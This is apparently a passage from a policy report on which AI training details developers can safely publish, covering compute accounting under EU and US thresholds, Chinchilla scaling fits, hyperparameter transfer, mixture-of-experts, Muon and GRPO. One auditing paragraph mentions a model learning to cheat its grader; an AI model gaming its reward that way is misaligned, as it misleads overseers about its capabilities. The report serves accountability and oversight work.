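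Large clusters are difficult to hide. A data centre for 100,000 chips needs planning permission and a connection to the electricity grid, and satellites can photograph its buildings and cooling equipment. Its electricity demand is a clue to the number of chips inside. Job adverts sometimes name the kind of chip or training method that new engineers will work with. None of this shows whether the chips are training a model, or which one.

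According to Erben and colleagues, xAI's cluster in Memphis reached 100,000 H100 chips in July 2024, and leading training runs usually last two to four months. At 20% to 60% utilisation, such a run on the whole cluster would use between 1.0 and 6.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Epoch AI estimates 4.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> for xAI's Grok-3, but it also worked from hardware, training time and company statements, so its estimate does not independently confirm the range.

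Longer runs would widen the range. Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, but it expects runs longer than about nine months to be uneconomic because chips and methods keep improving. A nine-month run would raise the upper limit for the Memphis cluster to about 1.4 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. The lower limit is already just above 10<sup>26</sup>, the threshold in the California and New York laws. If a developer trains its main model on a cluster of this size, confirming that the model is above the threshold reveals almost nothing new.

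### How to rate a set of figures

Harmless facts can become sensitive in combination, a risk that security specialists call the mosaic effect. Suppose DeepSeek had published only V3's compute, and someone had extracted the model's width from the API. The width alone gives 24 to 59 billion active parameters, and dividing the compute by six times that number gives 9 to 23 trillion tokens. Both ranges are within a factor of about 1.6 of the true totals, whereas the Chinchilla rule alone was wrong by a factor of 4.5. A reviewer who considered either fact separately would not have thought it dangerous.

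A reviewer can allow for this in four steps. The first is to list the figures the developer proposes to publish, along with those outsiders know or could find out, including figures for earlier models in the same family. DeepSeek-V2, for instance, had 236 billion parameters with 21 billion active, so each token used 8.9% of the network, compared with 5.5% in V3. Anyone who has both pairs of figures can see that the developer moved to using a smaller share of the network for each token. The second step is to use the two formulas to calculate everything that follows from the list. The third is to base the rating on the most hazardous figure, whether listed or calculated. The fourth is to check whether publishing a less precise figure would prevent the calculation.

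Rounding often conceals less than a developer might expect. If DeepSeek had published V3's active parameters and rounded its compute to 3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, an outsider could still have estimated the token count at 11 to 16 trillion. If it had instead given the compute only as between 10<sup>24</sup> and 10<sup>25</sup>, the range would have been 4.5 to 45 trillion.

The next table rates five sets of figures. The ratings are judgements, not measurements.

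| Figures published | What an outsider can calculate | Help to a builder | Use for accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Parameters and tokens, with errors of several-fold or more | Very little | Shows which laws apply and how fast compute is growing |
| Compute and chip-hours | Utilisation | Little, mainly a sign of how well the developer runs its chips | Lets a regulator check one figure against the other |
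| Compute and active parameters | Tokens | Some, because it shows the split between model size and text | Little beyond compute alone |
| Compute, active parameters and total parameters | Tokens, and the share of the network each token uses | More, because it adds a choice about architecture | Little beyond compute alone |
| Compute and test scores | How efficient the training method is, but not why | Little directly, though rivals learn that there is something to find | Lets forecasters separate better methods from larger runs |

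A developer that wants to publish two totals should therefore pair compute with chip-hours rather than with parameters. The chip-hours make the compute figure easier to check and reveal little about the model. Erben and colleagues similarly recommend the chip formula to regulators as the main method, because it is simple, doesn't depend on the training technique, and uses hardware figures, which developers usually protect less than architecture and dataset size. A cloud company that rents out the chips could also confirm the hours without seeing the model.

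When outsiders have to guess some of the inputs, the two formulas typically agree only within a factor of two. A regulator could therefore detect a developer that reported a fifth of its true compute but not one that left out 20%. This imprecision can benefit a developer close to a threshold. If it reports 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and is accurate to within the 30% that the European Commission allows, the true figure could be as high as 1.04 × 10<sup>25</sup>, above the EU threshold.

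Disagreement between the formulas can be useful evidence. The guidelines list a language model with 1 billion parameters that took 370,000 hours on H100 chips, which the Commission converts to 6.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP by assuming 50% utilisation. By the token formula, this would mean about 108 trillion training tokens, three times as many as any other model on the list. An auditor could ask which explanation is right: the developer used an extraordinary amount of text, the chips ran far below 50% utilisation, or they spent much of their time on other work, such as running a larger model to teach the small one.

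### What a compute figure may leave out

Two developers can do the same work and report very different compute totals, depending on what they count. The European Commission's rules start from the principle that a developer assessing whether its model poses systemic risk should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The token formula can fall well short of that total. If a model writes 100 practice answers and the developer trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Writing takes two operations per parameter per token, and training takes six. If all the answers have the same length and the same model writes and learns from them, the true total is more than four times what the formula gives for the 10 answers used in training.

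The Commission excludes compute that helps a model only through what people learn, such as exploratory research and failed experiments, and compute used to train teacher models for distillation. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue that exclusions like these let developers move work into exempt categories, and that a developer should count everything it spends on a project.

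| Activity | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed or abandoned experiments | Leave out | Leave out | Count |
| Writing private synthetic data | Count, including discarded samples | Leave out in principle, though the AI Act mentions it | Count |
| Training a teacher model | Leave out | Leave out, but count the compute used to run it | Count |
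| Safety tests | Leave out | Leave out | Leave out if the tests only reduce risks to society |

The disagreement is partly about what the number is for. Erben and colleagues want a proxy for what a model can do, and an abandoned experiment adds nothing to the finished model, although its lessons may help many later models. Casper and colleagues worry more about developers that try to stay below a threshold, and use DeepSeek-V3 as their example. DeepSeek stated that its $5.576 million figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but the figure also leaves out the cost of training DeepSeek's R1 models, from which V3 learned reasoning.

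The rule for which compute to count can change a model's legal status. DeepSeek-V3's total is 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which is below the EU threshold. If final runs took the same share of DeepSeek's research compute as at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, and all of that research counted towards V3, the total would be roughly 1.5 to 3.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which is above the threshold. This is an upper estimate, because research serves several models and performs fewer operations per dollar than a final run.

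Combining models creates a similar problem. Suppose a developer joins ten models, each trained with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest model and report 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, because they think joining the models probably adds few new abilities. They acknowledge that a developer could use this rule to hide compute. The Commission's rule counts the compute used to train all the weights, which gives 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

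A published total therefore needs a short statement of what it includes. Casper and colleagues go further and ask for an itemised report that auditors can inspect. This report is more sensitive than the total because it would show how the developer divided its compute between pre-training, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, which is part of the training recipe. A developer could give the breakdown to a regulator in confidence and publish the total with a list of the categories it counted.

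Companies that modify other companies' models also need to know the total training compute. Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model may take on a model developer's legal duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a note by the London law firm Slaughter and May. For DeepSeek-V3, a third is about 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Under the EU's documentation form, the compute figure goes to regulators but not to the companies modifying the model. The guidelines provide substitute thresholds for companies that cannot reasonably know or estimate the original figure, but a published total would let them apply the one-third test itself.

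## Scaling fits and hyperparameter transfer rules

A compute total records how much computation a training run used, while a scaling fit predicts how well a larger run would perform. A transfer rule lets a developer choose the settings for a large model from tests on a small one. Researchers have published both methods in detail, but a developer can still keep its own results private, as OpenAI did with the constants of its GPT-4 fit.

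### How developers make a scaling fit

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues asked how to divide a fixed compute budget between a bigger model and more text. For each of nine budgets, from 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, they trained models of several sizes, giving the smaller models more text so that each run used the full budget.

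For each of nine compute budgets, the researchers plotted final loss against model size and got a U-shaped curve. Models that are too small cannot capture the patterns in the text, and models that are too large use up the budget before they have seen enough text. The researchers fitted a line through the lowest points of the nine curves on a logarithmic scale and extended it to larger budgets. The best number of parameters and the best number of tokens both grew roughly as the square root of compute, so a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about 3.2 times as large on about 3.2 times as much text.

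They also fitted a single equation to the results of more than 400 runs, on models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters:

L(N, D) = E + A / N<sup>α</sup> + B / D<sup>β</sup>

L is the final loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The fitted constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the loss that would remain even with a perfect model, because nobody can predict text exactly. The second term, A/N<sup>α</sup>, is the added loss from having a finite number of parameters, and the third, B/D<sup>β</sup>, is the added loss from training on a finite number of tokens. If a developer always splits its training compute C optimally between parameters and tokens, the equation reduces to L(C) = aC<sup>b</sup> + c, with b ≈ −0.15 and c = 1.69, which is the form OpenAI fitted for GPT-4.

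Hoffmann and colleagues tested the result by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The equation predicts a loss of about 1.94 for Chinchilla and 1.99 for Gopher. Despite this small difference in predicted loss, Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and Gopher scored 60.0%. By the same equation, a model with 35 billion parameters trained on 700 billion tokens would have matched Gopher's loss with about 30% of its compute.

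### How Chinchilla corrected an earlier fit

Gopher's proportions followed an earlier rule from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). The paper found that loss falls predictably as model size, data and compute increase. It concluded that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73 and the number of training tokens as compute to the power 0.27. By that rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make its model more than five times as large but less than double its training text.

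Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which developers lower gradually during training. Much of the improvement comes near the end, when the rate is low. Kaplan and colleagues gave all their models the same long schedule and used the losses partway through as estimates for shorter runs. These estimates were too high, mostly at small budgets, because a model whose schedule ended at that point would have done better. As a result, the best model size appeared to grow faster with compute than it does. Many of the earlier models were also very small, with fewer than 100 million parameters.

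Other developers copied the approach. Jurassic-1, Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG had between 178 and 530 billion parameters, and each, like GPT-3, was trained on about 300 billion tokens. A published fit doesn't always help the people who use it, but publication let another laboratory find the mistake so that every developer could avoid it.

The Chinchilla fit is uncertain. Hoffmann and colleagues used three fitting methods, which put the best model for Gopher's budget at between 40 and 70 billion parameters. Entering the printed constants into the equation gives about 32 billion instead of the reported 40 billion, apparently because the published exponents are rounded. A replication attempt, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), disputed the reported confidence intervals. Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable large runs and saw signs that even smaller models might be best at large budgets.

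An approximate answer is usually good enough, however, because loss changes little near the optimal model size. At Gopher's compute budget, the published equation predicts that a 70-billion-parameter model would have a loss less than 0.01 above that of the optimal 32-billion-parameter model. The developer could make up the difference with about 20% more compute. A rival who knows the rough rule therefore gains little from learning the exact optimum.

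### Why developers now use more text than the rule recommends

According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), developers still train small models on far more data than the Chinchilla rule recommends because the rule leaves out the cost of using the model. A rough calculation shows how much use justifies the extra training.

By the Chinchilla equation, a model with 10 billion parameters would need about 14 trillion training tokens to match Chinchilla's loss. Training it would take roughly 1.5 times as much compute as training Chinchilla, an extra 2.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. But generating each token would take a seventh as much compute, saving about 1.2 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP. These savings would offset the extra training compute after about 2.3 trillion tokens of output. The figures extend the fit well beyond the 500 billion tokens of its longest runs, so they illustrate the trade-off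 but do not predict how much compute a real model would need.

A developer's choice of split now also depends on how much it expects customers to use the model, so a rival with a different number of customers might choose badly if it copied the split.

### How hyperparameter transfer works

A scaling fit helps a developer choose a model's size but not its learning rate, and the best learning rate changes with size. Each unit in a neural network adds up signals from all the units in the layer before it. A common optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, moves each parameter by about the same small amount at every correction. When the previous layer is 8,192 units wide, a unit adds up 32 times as many of these small changes as when it is 256 wide, and the changes tend to push in the same direction. A learning rate that suits the narrow model can therefore make the wide one unstable.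 *Tensor Programs V* (2022), a paper partly by Microsoft researchers, reports that the best rate for a simple image classifier changed by about a factor of ten between these two widths.

If the learning rate were lowered for the whole network, the input layer would hardly learn, because this layer, which turns each token into a list of numbers, changes at the same speed at any width. The team's solution, called maximal update parametrization, scales each part of the network separately. With the common optimiser, it divides the learning rate of the hidden and output layers by the width and leaves the input layer's rate alone. It also starts the output layer with smaller values and changes how the model scales its attention scores, which determine how strongly one token affects another. All the layers then change at a similar speed whatever the width, and the best setting stays roughly the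 same.

Suppose a developer has found the best learning rate for a model 256 units wide. For a model 4,096 units wide, the developer divides the hidden layers' rate by 16 and keeps the input layer's rate the same.

The team tested this on a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters. They built a proxy, a smaller copy with about 40 million parameters, and trained it 467 times with randomly chosen settings. Of these trials, 350 used 4 billion tokens and 117 used 16 billion, while the full model would process 300 billion. The cost of the search relative to the full run was

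40 million × (350 × 4 billion + 117 × 16 billion) / (6.7 billion × 300 billion) ≈ 7%.

The same trials on the full-sized model would have taken about 11 times as much compute as the final run. The model trained with the transferred settings beat the original GPT-3 of the same size and came close to the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3. Better settings may not explain all of the gain, because the team also used a newer way of encoding token positions, which it had mistakenly left out of its comparison model, and trained at higher numerical precision after the first attempts failed.

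### What transfer saves on a large run

The saving grows with the size of the final model because the proxy can stay small. The table applies the same 467 trials to DeepSeek-V3, which has 37 billion active parameters and took 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train. This assumes the rule works for mixture-of-experts models, which the team did not test.

| Where the developer tests the settings | Compute for the search | Share of the final run |
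|---|---|---|
| Proxy with 40 million parameters | 7.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP | 0.02% |
| Proxy with 1 billion parameters | 2.0 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | 0.6% |
| Full model, with the same shortened trials | 7.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | 22% |

A careful developer would probably choose the larger proxy and check a few settings on medium-sized models, and the search would still use far less compute than one on the full model.

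Scaling rules can raise or lower the hazard of publishing hyperparameters. Published settings are more useful to a rival if the developer also describes its scaling rule, because the rival can then convert them to another width. Without the rule, copying the settings can make training fail. In the team's translation experiments, training diverged when it used settings copied directly from a model a quarter as wide. But a rival that knows the public rule can also search for its own settings with little compute, which makes published ones less valuable. One analyst thought GPT-3's settings would save a replicator 8% of the compute, which is more than ten times the compute used in the billion-parameter search.

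Not every setting transfers. The best values for settings that stop a model from memorising its data, such as dropout and weight decay, depend on how much data there is. The starting scale of the parameters transfers poorly between models with different numbers of layers. The team also warns that settings may not transfer to different data or tasks.

### Scaling fits for reinforcement learning

Pre-training fits predict loss, but reinforcement learning developers usually measure the share of problems that a model solves, which cannot exceed 100%. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, therefore fitted an S-shaped curve:

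R(C) = R<sub>0</sub> + (R<sub>max</sub> − R<sub>0</sub>) / (1 + (C<sub>mid</sub> / C)<sup>k</sup>)

R is the pass rate after C chip-hours of reinforcement learning, R<sub>0</sub> is the starting rate and R<sub>max</sub> is the ceiling. C<sub>mid</sub> is the compute needed for half the possible gain, and k sets how steeply the curve rises. The fitted k for the researchers' own method was about 2. At that value, a developer gets 80% of the possible gain with twice C<sub>mid</sub> and 94% with four times C<sub>mid</sub>.

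Most of the experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters and math problems that a program could grade. The researchers set aside 1,000 problems and measured the pass rate on them every 100 training steps. They left out roughly the first 1,500 chip-hours, when the score rises quickly, and fitted a curve to the remaining points.

In the longest run, the curve fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours predicted a pass rate ceiling of 64.5%, and the rate levelled off near 65% when the researchers continued to 100,000 hours. The kind of power law used for pre-training would have predicted a ceiling of 100% from the same data, or 74% without the first 5,000 hours. Three repeated runs gave ceilings within 1.5 percentage points of each other, so the researchers treat differences of up to 2 points as noise.

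The predictions covered a much shorter range than pre-training fits do. The longest run was only twice as long as the part used for fitting, and a run on a larger mixture-of-experts model was less than three times as long. In pre-training, OpenAI's small models used at most a thousandth of the compute GPT-4 used. Each curve applies to only one model and one set of training problems. The larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, which nobody could have calculated from the smaller model's curve. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since extended to cover this work, judges increasing model size the most effective way to scale among those the researchers tried.

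The test problems came from the same collection as the training problems. Performance on a separate mathematics competition also improved, but the researchers did not fully study how far the gains carry over. They tested a mixture of mathematics and code only briefly and left conversations and multi-step tasks for later work. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) addresses the narrower question of how to scale the compute used to generate a model's practice attempts.

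Scaling fits help developers choose between methods. In one comparison, small batches gave better results early on, but larger batches overtook them. A developer that compared only the early results would have chosen the wrong batch size. Fitting a curve to those results could have predicted the reversal without a full run.

### Producing a fit and copying one

Hoffmann and colleagues do not report the total compute used for their runs, but a rough estimate is possible. If the nine budgets were evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale and each covered seven model sizes, the 63 runs would have taken about 3.9 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, or 7% of Chinchilla's compute. At the same proportion, the tests for a run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take about ten times the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. A developer willing to extrapolate a thousandfold, as OpenAI did, might use only 1% of the final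 run's compute for tests. The reinforcement learning study took more than 400,000 chip-hours, or more than $1.2 million at an assumed rent of $3 an hour.

Scaling fits are expensive to produce but easy to copy (the Chinchilla equation has five constants), which would normally make publishing them hazardous. But a copied fit is useful only to someone training in nearly the same way. Kaplan and colleagues point out that some of their constants depend on the vocabulary and tokenization. A rival using different data or a different architecture will get a curve with a different level and possibly a different slope, and will need to run its own tests.

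The rule for dividing compute between model size and training data carries over better to other datasets. When Hoffmann and colleagues repeated their analysis on a different set of web pages, the best model size again grew as compute to the power 0.50. On computer code, the exponent was 0.53. Publishing this general finding could have saved about 70% of the compute for a developer using Gopher's ratio of model size to data, which by the earlier formula equals roughly 14 months of average progress. The finding is now public, so withholding it would no longer protect anyone.

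The hazard of publishing a laboratory's scaling constants depends mainly on what else is public. From the constants alone, a rival could learn how much the laboratory gains from more compute, which might encourage it to look for a better method. If the laboratory also published the data mixture, architecture and training code, the constants would save the rival the small runs, which take perhaps 1% to 7% of the final run's compute and some weeks of work. The constants would stop being useful when the laboratory changed its recipe.

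Publishing reinforcement learning fits needs more caution. Many groups can download the same open model and training problems, so they can use a fit even if it holds only for that model and dataset. A full test run in the study took 16,000 chip-hours, or about $48,000 at the assumed rent, far less than pre-training costs. A published curve could show a small team which method to spend its money on. The risk of misuse is small for fits on mathematics problems with known answers.

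### What forecasters and auditors can do with a fit

Forecasters can use a fit to estimate what a larger run would gain. With b = −0.15, ten times the compute cuts the removable loss, the part that training can eliminate, by about 30%. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* estimates that halving it takes about 90 times the compute. The paper also gives a simple way to convert loss to test scores. If a model must predict T tokens correctly to answer a question, and each prediction is independent, its accuracy is about e<sup>−LT</sup>, where L is the removable loss. For a ten-token answer and L = 0.25, accuracy is 8%. Ten times the compute raises it to 17%, and a hundred times to 29%. Real answers allow several wordings and their tokens are not independent, so a forecaster still has to check the conversion against actual scores.

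Forecasters already have this method and the Chinchilla constants, but not the current slope at the leading laboratories. If a laboratory had improved b from −0.15 to −0.20, ten times the compute would cut the removable loss by 37% instead of 30%, and a forecast based on the 2022 fit would underestimate the improvement. Publishing the slope to two decimal places would correct this and give a rival little help. The slope would be most useful alongside the compute figure, which forecasters need to tell where on the curve the next model will be. But a pre-training slope covers only part of a model's progress. Khatri and colleagues report that reinforcement learning took only 3.75% as much compute as pre-training for one DeepSeek model, but that OpenAI used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for o3 as for o1.

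An auditor can check whether a model turned out more capable than its developer expected, but only if the developer recorded its predictions before the run finished. Those predictions would need to include scores on tests of dangerous skills and the expected error. Suppose the developer predicted a 64.5% pass rate, give or take 2 points, and the model reached 72%. The auditor would have reason to check whether test problems had leaked into the training data or the model had learned to cheat the grader. If neither had happened, the developer may have planned its safety tests for a weaker model and should repeat them.

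| Detail | Help to a builder | Use for accountability |
|---|---|---|
| The method for making a fit or transferring settings | Almost none, because it is public | Lets an auditor judge whether a prediction was reasonable |
| The slope, rounded | Little, though it shows how much the developer gains from scale | Improves forecasts of larger runs |
| All the constants, without the recipe | Little more than the slope | Little more than the slope |
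| All the constants, with the recipe | Moderate, because it replaces the small runs | Lets an auditor recalculate the prediction in confidence |
| The predicted and actual results | Very little | Shows whether the model exceeded expectations |

An auditor would need the results and proof of when the developer made the prediction, as well as the method. Without that proof, a developer could adjust its fit after seeing the outcome and report that nothing surprising had happened. The developer could rule this out by sending the auditor its prediction before the run ends and letting the auditor inspect the small runs behind it confidentially. Even an accurate prediction of loss could miss a dangerous skill, because loss is an average over all kinds of text and can fall as expected while one skill improves much faster. The developer would therefore have to predict dangerous skills separately,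 and fits for individual skills have a much shorter track record than fits for loss.

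## Architecture choices and reinforcement learning methods

Much of the training method behind a scaling fit consists of the network's architecture, or layout, and the procedures that adjust its parameters. Developers of open models describe many of these choices, so a reviewer can check how much each one saves, what a rival would spend to find it, and whether the rival could detect it without a report.

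### Mixture of experts

In a mixture-of-experts layer, a router scores the experts for each token, sends the token to the few with the highest scores and combines their outputs. The model can therefore store knowledge in far more parameters than it uses for any one token.

The table uses figures from the developers' reports, *Kimi K2* (2025) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The K3 figures come from *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), an analysis that draws on the model's released files.

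| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) puts the compute saving from mixture-of-experts designs at about twofold, a figure it takes from other studies and does not test. Running every token through all of V4-Pro's parameters would have taken 33 times as much compute, but that ratio overstates the saving because a developer not using experts would train a much smaller network.

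A rival can copy the share of active parameters but may struggle to train the model. If the router sends most tokens to a few experts, the others learn little. Kimi (2026), the Moonshot team behind K3, reports that routing became a major problem when only 16 of 896 experts were active, and that it needed a new balancing method. The team claims that K3 turns compute into performance about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, but this figure covers all the changes between the models, including better data. K3 came out a year after K2, and at the average rate of progress up to 2023, a year would have brought a gain of about 2.8 times.

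Without the weights, outsiders can easily misjudge the active share. When Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026, it did not disclose the number of active parameters, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Multiplying 2.8 trillion by 16/896 gives 50 billion. This is half the true figure because every token also passes through parts of the network outside the experts. Ten days after the announcement, Moonshot released the weights and configuration, so anyone could read the exact layout.

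The active parameter count can also matter to a regulator. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, so the token formula gives 9.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, just below the EU threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. For V3, a more detailed count was about 12% higher than the formula's estimate. The same correction would put V4-Pro above the threshold even before post-training.

### Cheaper attention

In attention, a model compares the current token with earlier ones to decide which are relevant. In the standard design, it compares each new token with every earlier one, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. The model also stores numbers for every earlier token in a cache.

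DeepSeek-V4 uses two attention designs that need less computation, each in different layers. Compressed sparse attention merges the cache entries of every few tokens into one, then uses a quick scoring step to pick the most relevant entries and compares the new token only with those. Heavily compressed attention merges far more tokens into each entry and compares the new token with all the entries. Both designs keep the most recent tokens unmerged because those are usually the most relevant.

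DeepSeek estimates that, with a million-token context, V4-Pro needs 27% of the arithmetic per token and 10% of the cache that V3.2 needs, although V4-Pro has more active parameters. These savings apply to running the model. They could also reduce the compute needed for reinforcement learning on long tasks, because the model generates many long attempts, but they are little help in estimating the compute needed for pre-training.

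K3 keeps a fixed-size running summary in 69 of its 93 layers and an entry for every token in the other 24. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* reports about the same proportion of layers that keep every entry, one in four, in an earlier and much smaller Moonshot model and as the median of seven models from 2026. If several developers already use a similar ratio, publishing it again adds almost no hazard.

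An outsider could time a closed model's responses to inputs of different lengths. A steep rise in response time would suggest standard attention, but the provider's hardware and its reuse of earlier calculations would make the result less clear. The same analysis listed the attention design of a 2.4-trillion-parameter model as undisclosed, because its developer had previewed the model without releasing the layout.

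### Newer optimisers

AdamW, the usual optimiser, scales the change to each parameter separately. Muon, a newer optimiser, treats a layer's parameters as a single grid of numbers. A typical update to this grid is strong in a few directions and weak in many others. Muon evens out these strengths, so the model also learns from the weak directions.

It does this by applying a short formula repeatedly. If s is the strength of one direction and the target is 1, each round in DeepSeek-V4's version replaces s with

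3.4445s − 4.7750s<sup>3</sup> + 2.0315s<sup>5</sup>.

A strength of 0.1 becomes 0.34 after one round and 0.99 after two. DeepSeek runs eight rounds, then two more with different constants that bring the strengths very close to 1. The rule needs only six constants, so anyone who sees it can copy it.

Moonshot reported in 2025 that, in its own measurements, the Muon optimiser needed about half as much compute as AdamW to reach the same loss. Gundlach and colleagues found gains of less than twofold from choosing a better optimiser, but they studied techniques only up to 2023, before Muon. Moonshot had to modify Muon to prevent instability, and then trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in loss.

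*Dion3* (2026) estimates that Muon's extra calculation would take 2% of training time in an idealised version of a Kimi K2 run and 17% in another idealised set-up. If Muon halves the rest of the work, it cuts total training time by 49% in the first case and 40% in the second. Part of the benefit therefore depends on engineering that is not in the formula.

A model's optimiser is much harder to detect than its architecture. The configuration file that users need to run a model describes its layers but does not have to name the optimiser. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can reveal some of the techniques used to train them, though an optimiser may leave no obvious sign. If Moonshot and DeepSeek had kept Muon secret, rivals would probably have had to learn about it from staff or discover it in their own tests.

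### What it costs to rediscover a technique

Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimated the compute used to develop such techniques in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. He listed 36 pre-training innovations that Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 used, found the paper that introduced each one, and added up the compute for every model trained in that paper. He also recorded the speed of the hardware.

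The table gives five of his estimates. The last column converts them to dollars at the price DeepSeek gave for V3's pre-training, about $1.60 per 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP. Older chips cost far more per operation, so the column shows what repeating the experiments might cost now.

| Technique | Year | Compute in the original paper | Cost at V3's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP | $65 |
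| Grouped-query attention, which shrinks the cache | 2023 | 1.9 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP | $3,100 |
| DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design | 2024 | 1.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | $190,000 |
| Multi-head latent attention, which compresses the cache | 2024 | 1.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | $250,000 |
| Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens ahead | 2024 | 3.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | $620,000 |

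Of the 36 innovations, the one that took the most compute used only about 12% as much as V3's final run, and nine took a negligible amount. Most of those nine were faster ways to do the same calculation, so the researchers did not need to train a whole model to check the result. Some did need large clusters. Researchers used hardware with the speed of nearly 500 H100s to test one method for dividing a model among chips.

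Barnett estimates that half the innovations would have been possible under either a limit equal to GPT-2's training compute or a limit of eight H100 chips. But among innovations that took a significant amount of compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median will reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 2028, which would cost about $1.6 million at V3's price per FLOP.

These totals leave out failed ideas, later tests at larger scale and the earlier research behind each paper. They also cover only pre-training techniques in open models. Barnett describes them as a lower bound on the compute researchers used, but not on the compute they needed, since they could have managed with less.

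The table omits the cost of failed ideas, so its figures are closer to the cost of copying a known idea than to the cost of finding it. A rival who learns from a paper that latent attention works could confirm it for roughly the amount in the table, while one who knows only that the cache is too large would also have to pay for the ideas that fail.

### Techniques that pay off at large scale

Gundlach and colleagues tested how compute savings change with the size of the training run. They trained Transformers and LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary, with about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a modest loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. They extrapolated a gap of about 77-fold at the compute developers typically used in 2017.

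Most other techniques saved about the same proportion of compute at every scale. Newer activation functions, normalisation, position encodings and learning-rate schedules each saved less than half the compute, and a Transformer with all of these changes improved with scale at nearly the same rate as one without them. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the individual savings, including the one from switching from the LSTM, gives a 21.7-fold saving, but the measured saving from combining them was 7.9-fold. A rival who copies several published techniques should therefore expect to save less than the individual results imply.

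The researchers estimate by extrapolation that pre-training became about 3,360 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The Transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale. The total gain means that the compute needed for a given result halved about every 11 months, rather than every eight. For very small runs of 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, the gain was perhaps only 20-fold, or one halving every two and a half years. A trick that halves the compute for small models could therefore give a small team a longer head start than the eight-month rule suggests.

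The extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude, and better tuning might have helped the LSTM. The researchers also did not test data or mixture of experts. Their direct measurements still support the narrower finding that the Transformer's advantage grew with compute.

A technique that works only at large scale could look useless in a small experiment, so a team without a large cluster might discard it. The technique would then stay secret from such teams for longer. This argument does not apply to the Transformer, because its inventors demonstrated it with very little compute.

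Economists and forecasters disagree about how far the argument applies to future research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reaches opposite results with two models. In one, research effort can readily replace compute. In the other, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, it can hardly replace compute at all. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes that it is still unclear whether experiments must grow with the largest training runs. If they must, Barnett's figures are weak evidence of how much compute it would take to rediscover the next important technique.

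### The parts of a reinforcement learning recipe

A reinforcement learning recipe starts with tasks, such as mathematics problems, programming jobs or simulated office work. A verifier, or grader, gives each attempt a reward. For mathematics, the verifier can be a program that compares the answer with the correct one. For open-ended writing, it is often another model trained to predict which responses people prefer. An update rule then changes the model's parameters so that successful attempts become more likely.

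DeepSeek's update rule, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares attempts at the same problem. The model writes several answers, and each answer's score is

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts, two of them correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt scores +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every attempt scores zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

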